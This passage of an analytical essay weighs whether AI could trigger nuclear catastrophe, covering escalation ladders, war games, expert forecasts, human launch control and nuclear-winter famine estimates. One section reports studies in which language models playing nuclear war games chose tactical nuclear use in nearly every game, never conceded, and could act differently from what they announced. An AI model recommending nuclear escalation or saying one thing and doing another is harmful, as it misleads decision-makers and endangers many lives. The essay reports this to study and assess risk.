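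These advantages help only if the defender uses them in time. Winter-Levy says that the Soviet Union was slow to change how it built and operated its submarines while the United States was tracking them. The Soviet Union could tolerate the delay because it also had hundreds of missiles on land. Such a delay would be much more dangerous for a country that relies on one submarine at sea.

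## Would one more nuclear use lead to general nuclear war?

A government that fears losing its nuclear weapons may use one early, so AI search could lead to a nuclear detonation even if it never finds a submarine. Premise 4 is that one more use would lead to general nuclear war and that society would not survive that war. If each of these claims had a 50 percent chance of being true, the chance that one more use would end society would be only 25 percent. The first claim depends heavily on what "one more use" means.

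### Four readings of "one more use"

The second use of a nuclear weapon in war destroyed much of Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, three days after Hiroshima, and Japan announced its surrender within a week. Society survived, but only one state had nuclear weapons then, so no other state could retaliate with them.

"One more nuclear use" more naturally means the next use in war, which would be the first since 1945. It could range from a single warning explosion over the sea to the destruction of a city. The risk of escalation also depends on the target, since a state that bombed a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally might face no nuclear reply.

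One more use could also lead to a limited exchange, in which both sides use some nuclear weapons but hold most of them back. Anyone who thinks one detonation would lead to general war has to explain why neither side would stop at that point.

Finally, "one more nuclear use" could mean an attack that kills on a nuclear scale by other means, such as a drone swarm or a pathogen. This would lead to nuclear war only if someone answered it with nuclear weapons, which some states reserve the right to do. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might use nuclear weapons after a significant non-nuclear strategic attack. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across its border among the conditions for nuclear use. But when Ukrainian drones attacked Russian bombers, including nuclear-capable types, in June 2025,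 Russia replied with conventional weapons. That attack killed few people, though, so it is weak evidence about how a state would respond to 100,000 deaths. A pathogen would probably put less pressure on leaders to retaliate at once, because it could spread for weeks before anyone knew who had released it.

The rest of the argument concerns the next use of an actual nuclear weapon between nuclear-armed states, since that case is the most likely to lead to a wider war.

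### How a limited nuclear war could grow

In *On Escalation* (1965), the American strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, from a vague crisis to a "spasm" war in which both sides fire everything they have. Twenty-four of the rungs come after the first real use of nuclear weapons. Kahn thought that a nuclear war could stop at many of these rungs, especially if one side had "escalation dominance", meaning that it would do better than its rival at the next rung up, which would give the rival a reason to stop.

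The economist Thomas Schelling was more interested in crises where neither side has that advantage. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) quotes his description of nuclear crises as a "competition in risk taking" and retells one of his examples. Two climbers are roped together on a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, and the other may give in to end the danger. On this view, a small nuclear strike is frightening mainly because of what might follow, so it puts pressure on the enemy only if there is a real chance that the war will get out of control.

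A simple model shows how much this depends on people's willingness to back down. Suppose that the two sides take turns to escalate. At each step there is a chance q that they lose control and general war follows, and a chance r that someone backs down and the fighting stops. Otherwise the contest goes on to another step. Only the steps that end the contest matter to the result, so the chance that it ends in general war is

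q / (q + r).

| Chance of losing control at each step (q) | Chance that someone backs down at each step (r) | Chance of general war |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 9% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% |

A 5 percent risk at each step may seem acceptable to a leader who expects the enemy to give in soon. If the enemy is thinking the same way, r is small and the risk accumulates until general war is as likely as not. Because the risks already taken are in the past, each new step always looks about as reasonable to the leader as the last.

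In a real war, q and r would change as the fighting grew. Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, argued in 1981 that q would rise because even a limited nuclear attack could wreck the radars, headquarters and communications that leaders need to keep a war limited. Leaders might not know how many weapons had exploded or be able to reach the enemy to propose a ceasefire. A state that thought its remaining missiles were in danger would also have more reason to fire them.

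Schelling gave a reason to expect r to be low. Two enemies who cannot talk to each other need limits that both can recognise. They can both recognise "no nuclear weapons", because everyone can see whether a state has kept to it, but not "no more than five small ones, and only on military bases", because the other side may have a different number in mind and may not agree about what counts as a base. After the first detonation, the two sides would have lost the clearest stopping point and would have to find another while under attack.

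### What war games have shown

In June 1983 American officials and officers tested their plans for a war with the Soviet Union in a secret game called Proud Prophet. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took part, which made the game more realistic than most. According to *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012), by the political scientist Paul Bracken, the American side used limited nuclear strikes to try to persuade the Soviet side to stop. The Soviet team treated these strikes as an attack on the nation and responded with an enormous strike. The game ended with half a billion people dead and at least as many likely to die later of radiation and hunger.

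The game is good evidence that experienced people following real plans can fail to keep a nuclear war limited. It is weaker evidence about what the Soviet Union would have done, because Americans played the Soviet leaders. It was also a single game, and another group might have stopped escalating.

The best-known recent simulation is Plan A, a four-minute video that researchers at Princeton University released in 2019. It follows a war between Russia and NATO, using the researchers' estimates of each side's forces, war plans and targets.

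| Stage | What happens | People killed or injured |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Russia fires one nuclear weapon, and NATO replies with one | Not given |
| Battlefield | Russia uses 300 warheads against NATO bases and troops, and NATO uses about 180 | 2.6 million in three hours |
| Nuclear forces | NATO fires 600 warheads at Russian nuclear forces, and Russia launches its missiles before they arrive | 3.4 million in 45 minutes |
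| Cities | Each side aims five to ten warheads at each of the other's 30 largest cities and economic centres | 85.3 million in 45 minutes |

In the video Plan A, a nuclear war kills about 34 million people and injures 57 million in the first few hours, without counting fallout. The researchers wrote the sequence of escalation themselves, so the video doesn't show how likely escalation is, though it is often cited as if it had found that one nuclear shot leads to general war. More than 90 percent of the casualties come in the final stage, so leaders who had already fired more than a thousand warheads could still prevent most of the harm by stopping before then.

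Other games have ended with more restraint. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied games that American officials played between 1958 and 1972, and found that most players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In *The Bomb* (2020), the journalist Fred Kaplan describes a scenario that President Obama's National Security Council played twice, in which Russia, losing a war in the Baltic states, fires one low-yield nuclear weapon. A group of deputies chose to continue the conventional war and isolate Russia diplomatically. The cabinet members decided to reply with a nuclear strike on Belarus, which had played no part in the war. The outcome of a real crisis may therefore depend on which officials make the decisions.

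### Why it might stop

Leaders would be far more afraid in a real nuclear war than in a war game, and fear might lead them to accept terms they would otherwise refuse. Crises that did not reach nuclear use provide some evidence of this. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account of autumn 2022, when American intelligence put the chance that President Putin would use tactical nuclear weapons at 50 percent if Ukraine encircled the Russian troops in Kherson. The estimate apparently set off a diplomatic campaign to warn Russia against using them. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said that the United States hesitated to send Ukraine long-range weapons partly because of concern about nuclear use, and that a rise in the risk from 5 to 15 percent was enough to matter.

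This supports a high r, but it also shows why a state might try nuclear threats. If fear makes the other side cautious, the state can gain by frightening it.

A state that uses one nuclear weapon will usually want something less than the destruction of its enemy, such as halting an invasion or saving its own government. Once it has that, it has no reason to continue, and the other side may prefer a bad settlement to losing its cities. The target could also punish the attacker with conventional weapons instead of nuclear ones. Many of the experts in the Carnegie study thought the United States would be unlikely to answer a nuclear test or demonstration with a detonation of its own.

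The study gives the most direct evidence on what specialists expect after a first use. In 2024 it brought 36 experts to three workshops on American crises with North Korea, Russia and China. The experts included nuclear specialists, country specialists and forecasters with strong track records. Each workshop considered four hypothetical crises that began with 25 deaths. The participants estimated the chance of moving from each stage to the next: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert, nuclear use by the adversary in its region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear attack on an American state. The study used these estimates to calculate where each crisis was most likely to end.

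In about two-thirds of cases, the estimates implied that a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's first use and least likely to reach an American state. The estimates rarely followed the most pessimistic pattern, in which the war was more likely to end at each later stage than at the one before.

This is more encouraging than Proud Prophet, but less than it first appears. The study counts an estimate as optimistic if an attack on an American state is the least likely of three possible outcomes after the first nuclear use. The chance of that outcome could be anything below one in three, so someone who thought there was a 30 percent chance that a first use would lead to nuclear strikes on America could count as an optimist. The study also counts any nuclear explosion outside a state's own territory as use, and participants thought the most likely first use was a test or demonstration.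 They might have been much less hopeful about a bomb on an airbase.

Above all, the participants disagreed enormously. In one of the China scenarios, their highest and lowest estimates of the chance of all-out war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. When the researchers asked for a practical way to reduce the risk at the stage that mattered most by their own estimates, participants often struggled to think of one, especially for the later stages.

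### The norm against nuclear use

Some scholars think fear of retaliation is not the only reason no one has used nuclear weapons since 1945. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist, calls the restraint a nuclear taboo, which she defines as "a de facto prohibition against the use of nuclear weapons" (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz), backed by an expectation of terrible consequences for anyone who breaks it. The strongest evidence comes from wars in which retaliation was unlikely. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, although North Vietnam had none and the Americans were losing. Others, including T. V. Paul, prefer to call the restraint a tradition, which is weaker than a taboo because a state can more easily set it aside.

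Survey experiments suggest that the American public feels little taboo against using nuclear weapons. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a plan to destroy a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. When conventional and nuclear weapons were equally likely to succeed, about 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear option. When the nuclear option was twice as likely to succeed, about half preferred it.

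In a 2017 study, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which the president could either invade, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad, which would kill 100,000 civilians. A majority preferred the bomb. When the researchers raised the number of civilian deaths to two million, slightly under half preferred it, but nearly 60 percent still said they would approve if the president chose it.

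The respondents knew their answers would have no consequences, and Iran in the scenario could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Their answers are better evidence that the public would not stop a president from using nuclear weapons than that a president would use them. Pauly's games suggest that officials would be reluctant to use them, although the games are more than fifty years old.

The effect of a nuclear attack on the norm itself is less clear. Pictures of a burned city in 2027 might make leaders everywhere more determined never to repeat the attack, as Hiroshima did. Or the attacker might get what it wanted, and other states would learn that nuclear weapons are usable. Either effect would probably come too late to influence that war. The Carnegie participants generally agreed that a wish to protect the norm would have little influence on whether the United States responded.

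### How likely is a nuclear catastrophe?

The largest survey on the subject, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), asked for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among 110 specialists and 1 percent among 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. A sample of the American public said 10 percent. Spread evenly over about twenty years, the specialists' figure is roughly one chance in 400 each year, and the superforecasters' is one in 2,000.

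The survey did not ask how often one nuclear use would lead to many, but we can make a rough guess by comparing it with a 1997 survey, which Williams and colleagues also report. In 1997, eleven nuclear experts gave a 29 percent chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, or about 0.68 percent a year. The chance of a catastrophe in the newer survey is about 0.25 percent a year. If both were right, slightly more than a third of nuclear uses would kill 10 million people. But different people answered the two surveys 27 years apart, and only eleven answered the first, so the calculation shows only that informed people have not treated general war as the certain result of a first use.

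In the 2024 survey, Williams and colleagues asked how various events would change the risk. The median participant thought that it would make no difference if missile submarines became easier to detect, which counts somewhat against the fear that AI could cause a nuclear war by exposing them. The participants may have thought that such a change would be gradual or that states would adapt to it, and they answered before the AI advances of 2025 and 2026. By contrast, the median participant thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk.

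Nuclear wars are too rare for anyone to check these numbers or for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. In a 2005 survey, 79 security experts gave a median 20 percent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but that was the most likely outcome even if their estimate was right.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to use language models as players in nuclear war games. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports on 21 games between imaginary nuclear powers led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. It had 30 options, adapted from Kahn's ladder, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and an accident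 could turn a nuclear-level choice into a more violent action.

In 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range or less powerful weapons for use on or near a battlefield. Models reached all-out war only three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. In more than 300 turns, the models chose none of the menu's eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

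Opponents reduced their level of violence after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks, and after 18 percent of the moves that involved tactical nuclear use. If r in the model above is 18 percent and q is 5 percent, general war follows about 22 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when r is 50 percent.

The game's rules probably explain much of this behaviour. Whichever side escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won at once. All-out war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn. A player could therefore win on points with a move that in reality would destroy its own country, as Wiener warned. The rules may also have kept all-out war rare, because most games ended in a sudden victory, whereas a real state that had lost a war would still have its remaining missiles.

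Deadlines also mattered. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a time limit and in every game with one. When it played against itself in a crisis over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

The *Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* got a very different result six months later. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose among five options in 76 escalation scenarios written by international relations specialists. They repeated every question five times and varied the country the model was advising. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

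Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models cannot explain the gap. The gap is partly due to a game offering many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 percent chance of nuclear use each turn would use one in about 28 percent of games. GPT-5.2 did so in 64 percent. The rest must come from how the studies presented the choice, for example with deadlines, rewards for escalation and an opponent that was also escalating.

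The benchmark answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. That may reflect what models have learned about each country's real policy, so it is not necessarily a bias. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

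Neither study had human players for comparison. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China, but the game had no nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario affected their choices. A study by Rivera and colleagues in the same year did include nuclear options, and all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The obvious next experiment is to have people who have advised presidents play Payne's game.

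These games help show what advice a model might give and how easily a change of wording could alter it, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a real nuclear war would spread. A model has no family in the target area and no country to lose, and it has learned from decades of writing by strategists who treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Payne suggests that part of the human taboo may be visceral fear, which models do not have. Payne also raises the possibility that the taboo looks strong only because leaders have never been under enough pressure to break it.

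### Who may order a launch

No state is known to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will remain in control of that decision. President Biden and President Xi agreed on this principle in late 2024. Singer (2026) explains in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that an American law passed for the 2025 fiscal year also calls for a human role in nuclear decisions.

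The newest agreement is broader and vaguer. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times report, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, does not mention nuclear weapons. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work in practice.

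Singer, who studies technology and war, thinks the promises were easy to make because no leader would want to hand over such a decision. Politicians seldom doubt their own judgement, and authoritarian ones are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. Armed forces also have little need for AI in nuclear decisions. They want it for finding moving targets quickly, while most nuclear targets are large and already listed. Among more than 9,000 requests for AI projects from the Chinese military, none was for nuclear decisions.

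Paul Scharre and Michael Depp also say in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that putting AI into nuclear operations is clearly a lower priority for the Pentagon than using it for planning and intelligence, though work on protecting nuclear command networks from hackers continues.

Schwartz and Horowitz give a reason to be less confident. A nuclear threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, because the leader can always change their mind. A machine programmed to launch removes that chance. The Soviet Union built something close to this for retaliation, called Dead Hand. Once switched on, if it detected signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and could not contact the leadership, it gave launch authority to an officer in a bunker. The final decision was still made by a human, but one far more junior than the leaders.

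To test whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible, Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening nuclear war if NATO intervened. Some read that Russian leaders would decide whether to launch, and others that an automated system would. According to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, the automated threat made members of the public about 13 percent more likely to think that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and members of parliament about 9 percent more likely to favour withdrawing from Estonia's defence. The effects were moderate, and the paper calls the evidence that automation adds credibility somewhat inconsistent. A state could also get some of the benefit by falsely claiming to have such a system.

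Singer is probably right that governments will not soon give up the launch decision, since it would mean trading control over their survival for a modest increase in credibility. But a human can make the final decision and still depend on machines for everything they know about the attack. The analyst whose chatbot misread a Chinese ship's cargo was in the loop, and so were the commanders who sent aircraft. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more missiles. An AI system that presented the same error as a confident, well-written assessment might have been harder to doubt.

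Singer says that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which rely partly on AI for guidance, could also cut the time for checking an alarm and choosing a response from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* warns that the American military is adding AI to systems that predict when an enemy is about to fire, so that it can disable the missiles before they launch. A president could order such an attack because of a wrong prediction without breaking any promise to keep humans in control.

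Full automation would be worse, as Schelling's climbers illustrate, because it strengthens a threat by making it impossible to back down. In the model above, only the chance that someone backs down keeps the risk of general war low. If only one side automates, the other can still give way, but if both do, r falls to zero and a contest that continues will end in general war, however small the risk at each step.

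## Would a nuclear war end society?

Premise 4 also requires that society would not survive a general nuclear war. People who claim this may mean very different outcomes, and each would need different evidence.

| Outcome | What people lose | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a city | Most of one city, while the country around it still works | Counts of the dead and surveys of the damage, as in 1945 |
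| National collapse | A country's government, industry and food supply | Survivors using up stocks faster than they can replace them |
| Global collapse | The same in most countries, including ones nobody attacked | Harm that crosses borders, such as crop failure, on a scale that starves neutral countries |
| Extinction | Everyone | No group anywhere able to feed itself until conditions improve |

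"The end of society" in the argument means a global collapse that lasts.

### How the cities of 1945 recovered

The Hiroshima bomb destroyed 42 of the city's 45 hospitals. The Nagasaki bomb killed about 900 doctors, nurses, professors, students and patients at the university hospital, according to a statement by IPPNW (2026), an international doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. Yet trams were running on part of Hiroshima's network within three days, and by the mid-1950s the city had more people than before the bombing.

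Tokyo also recovered from the firebombing of March 1945. Its population fell from about seven million in 1940 to half that in 1945, but passed its old total within ten years. The economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein (2002) compared the growth of Japan's cities with their pre-war trends and found that Nagasaki had caught up by about 1960 and Hiroshima by about 1975.

Japan had a lot of help rebuilding. The United States gave or lent it about $2.2 billion between 1946 and 1952, much of it as food after the terrible harvest of 1945, and American orders during the Korean War revived its factories. The bombed cities could also draw on the rest of Japan for builders, doctors and rice. Both atomic bombs exploded high above the ground, so they left little lasting contamination.

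The recovery of Hiroshima and Nagasaki after 1945 is strong evidence that losing a city does not end a society, even in a country that has just lost a war. It is a poor guide to general nuclear war, because the countries best able to help would be under attack themselves.

*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study for the US Congress, described recovery from a large attack as a race to restart production before survivors use up their stocks of food, fuel and spare parts. If they fail, hungry workers without fuel produce even less, and the economy keeps shrinking. Japan recovered partly because American ships kept adding to its stocks. The United States and Russia might well fail to recover after a war that killed hundreds of millions of people, even if the climate stayed the same. Their collapse would become global only if the harm reached countries that nobody bombed. Nuclear winter is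 the best-studied way this could happen.

### Nuclear winter, link by link

Scientists proposed the theory of nuclear winter in the early 1980s. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire, and hot air carries soot from the fires upwards. Rain washes most soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the dry layer above the weather, can stay there for years. Sunlight warms the dark soot and the air around it, and the warm air rises and carries the soot higher, as Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007) describe in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*. The soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. The land cools, rainfall declines, crops fail and people starve.

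The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is

S = n × A × F × e × r,

where n is the number of fires, A the area of each, F the weight of fuel that burns per square metre, e the share of that fuel that becomes soot, and r the share of the soot that gets above the rain. Suppose 100 bombs each burn 13 square kilometres, as the Hiroshima bomb did. If 300 kilograms of fuel burn per square metre, 1.6 percent of it becomes soot and 80 percent of the soot gets above the rain, then S is about 5 million tonnes. But if F, e and r are each half as large, S is only about 0.6 million tonnes. Several modest errors can therefore turn a global disaster into a small disturbance.

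A war in which India and Pakistan each used 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs would produce five million tonnes of soot, by the usual estimate. Mills, Toon and colleagues calculated in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014) that this much soot would bring the coldest average temperatures in 1,000 years. It would also destroy 20 to 50 percent of the ozone over populated areas, which would let in more ultraviolet light. After almost nine years, 37 percent of the soot would remain.

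Real fires support parts of this account. In 2017 the sun warmed smoke from forest fires in Canada, and the smoke rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. But the largest recent forest fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the India-Pakistan estimate.

The Second World War is a closer comparison. American bombers burned 461 square kilometres of 69 Japanese cities in 1945. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and Brian Zambri (2018) looked for a drop in world temperature from these fires and could not find one, although the records are too poor to rule out a drop of 0.1 to 0.2 °C. A hundred Hiroshima-sized fires would burn nearly three times the area burned in Japan, in days instead of six months.

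### How high would the soot rise?

The main challenge to these estimates comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Earlier studies had assumed how high the soot would rise. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2018) instead simulated the explosion and fire to calculate the height. The same India-Pakistan war produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the usual 5 million, but the vast majority stayed in the lower atmosphere, where weather occurs. The effect on global temperature was small, and no significant effect lasted beyond five years. When the researchers placed 5 million tonnes of soot between 9 and 13 kilometres up, their climate model produced cooling much like that in the earlier studies.

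The two groups therefore agree fairly well about what high soot would do. They disagree about whether it would get there.

Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, compares the two sides and sets out the objections from Robock's group. Reisner and colleagues modelled the buildings and vegetation of an Atlanta suburb because they did not want to use a foreign city as a target. Robock calculated that this gave the fire only 1.4 kilograms of fuel per square metre in the area that a Hiroshima-sized bomb would burn. A firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw in strong winds from all sides, needs about 40. The simulation also covered only 40 minutes, although the fires in Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for hours. It used dry air, so it left out the storm clouds that large fires create. Water condensing in those clouds releases heat that can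 push smoke higher.

In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), Reisner and colleagues concede that their earlier simulation did not produce a firestorm, but argue that one is unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because most buildings there are concrete, which would also smother fires when it collapsed. Hess reports that in their new simulations, raising the fuel load from 10 to 40 kilograms per square metre roughly doubled the soot, while raising it to 720 kilograms increased the soot only sixfold, because the fire ran short of oxygen. They also note that they had treated all the burned fuel as soot. According to Hess, they believe this overstated the amount of soot by a factor of 10 to 100. Rain from the storm clouds might also remove more smoke than the extra heat lifts.

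Robock's group has the stronger argument about the original simulation, because a fire in a leafy suburb cannot show what would happen in central Karachi or Mumbai. But the reply raises a problem for the higher estimates, which assume that soot increases in proportion to fuel. Neither side can settle the dispute with the available data, because nobody has good measurements of how the furniture and plastics that fill concrete buildings burn after a blast has collapsed the buildings on top of them.

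*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) modelled the same war with a third simulation of the smoke. Its results suggest that much of the disagreement comes from the choice of target. Fires in dense city centres would cool the world by 1 to 1.5 °C, according to a summary by ZME Science, while fires in suburbs would have little or no effect on the climate.

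Wagman's team worked at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory. This complicates the account in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), which finds that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling while those at weapons laboratories doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has affected their judgement. Such incentives are a reason to check the work carefully, but opponents of nuclear weapons have strong motives too, and neither side's motives are evidence about how high soot rises.

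### What the official reviews have found

At the request of the US Congress, the National Academies published an independent assessment in June 2025, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee reviewed each step from the choice of targets to the effects on society, but did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout, which was not part of its task. It found the greatest uncertainty in how cities burn and how people would respond, and warned that uncertainty accumulates from one step to the next. It did not estimate the number of deaths or choose between the findings of Los Alamos and Robock's group.

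The report therefore only weakly supports the claim that nuclear winter is certain, and it doesn't support the claim that scientists have refuted it. It recommended that government agencies organise comparisons between models and pay for new measurements. No federal agency had set up a research programme by October 2026, according to the lecture summary in CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). The lecturer, Brian Toon, was one of the scientists who first proposed nuclear winter.

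The United Nations is conducting its own review. The General Assembly voted in December 2024 to create a panel of 21 scientists, which will report to it in 2027, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. In November 2026, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the panel's work as continuing.

New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* reports that Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, who co-authored the 2019 reply, is on the panel. His presence should make it harder for the panel to ignore the doubts about soot. But its deputy chair Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bomb, has told reporters that the panel hopes to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. Critics will reasonably ask whether the panel is assuming that claim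 rather than testing it.

### How many people would starve?

The best-known famine estimates come from a 2022 study by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues, published in *Nature Food*. The researchers began with six amounts of soot, each matched to a possible war, and used a climate model to calculate the changes in sunlight, temperature and rain. They put these results into a crop model to estimate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and used another model to estimate the catch of sea fish. From the harvests and catch, they worked out how much food each country would have in the second year after the war.

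| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

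The wars that produce up to 47 million tonnes of soot are between India and Pakistan. In the largest war, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and China is also attacked. Farmland cools by almost 15 °C at the worst point, and crops yield about 90 percent fewer calories three to four years after the war. For comparison, the whole world was about 5 °C colder than today in the last ice age.

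The last column is a calculation of who could be fed, not a forecast of how people would behave. Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade stops and that people eat all stored food in the first year. They also assumed that half of the grain now fed to animals goes to people instead, and that each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 calories a day and everyone else nothing. The calculation uses the 2010 population of about 6.7 billion and does not subtract those who died in the war.

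Trade matters a great deal in the smaller wars. According to the study, if trade stopped with no war and no loss of crops, about 5 percent of people, or roughly 350 million, would not have enough domestic food. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war, where the number is lower only because people eat some of the grain that would have fed animals. The estimate for the smallest war therefore depends entirely on the assumption that trade stops. If countries shared food evenly after that war, everyone would have enough to stay active, even without using the animal feed.

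In theory, the world could still feed everyone even after a much larger war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot, if people ate all the crops now grown for animals, wasted nothing at home and distributed food equally. Governments would be unlikely to manage this. Several banned food exports during the price rises of 2007 and 2008, when harvests were close to normal. With 150 million tonnes of soot, the total food supply would fall by more than 70 percent even if households wasted nothing, so no system of sharing could save everyone.

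The largest war also uses 4,400 warheads, more than the roughly 4,000 that all nuclear states together now have on missiles or at bomber bases. The National Academies' largest scenario uses 2,000, on a mix of targets inside and outside cities. If half of them hit cities, and each of those produced as much soot as a warhead in Xia's largest war, the total would be about 34 million tonnes. That is close to the amount of soot in the war that leaves 2.1 billion people without food in Xia's table. The real figure could be higher, because the first thousand weapons would probably hit the densest cities, or far lower if Reisner is right about how soot rises.

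### Stocks, adaptation and food without much sun

The famine estimates leave out several ways people could respond. World grain stocks normally cover three or four months of use, and strict rationing would carry some of that food into the second year. But stocks cannot fill a gap that lasts most of a decade. Farmers could also switch to hardier crops or plant closer to the equator, if they could get the seed in time.

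Other researchers study "resilient foods", which people could produce with little sunlight. The engineer David Denkenberger, a co-founder of the research group Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, has proposed greenhouses, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that live on natural gas. Seaweed may be the most promising. Florian Jehn and colleagues (2024) calculated that tropical seaweed farms could supply the equivalent of 45 percent of the world's food needs within 9 to 14 months of a nuclear war, though much of that would be animal feed and fuel. Seaweed would grow faster after a larger war, because cooler surface water would mix more with the water below and bring up nutrients. The National Academies also expect this mixing, and estimate that it would temporarily raise surface nutrients by about 30 percent.

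These studies show that mass starvation is not physically inevitable, even after a severe nuclear winter. But survivors might not be able to build the farms, because they would need rope, boats and fuel at a time when banks and ports might not be working. Nobody has tried to expand any food industry that quickly.

Xia's estimates also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, damage from ultraviolet light, radioactive farmland and the loss of insects that pollinate crops, all of which would make the famine worse. Modern farms depend on fertiliser from a few exporters, including Russia, so a general war could cause famine in neutral countries even if little soot reached the stratosphere. Even if Los Alamos is right about soot, then, the rest of the world would not necessarily survive a general nuclear war. Reisner and colleagues have in any case modelled only a small regional war.

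### Could survivors rebuild?

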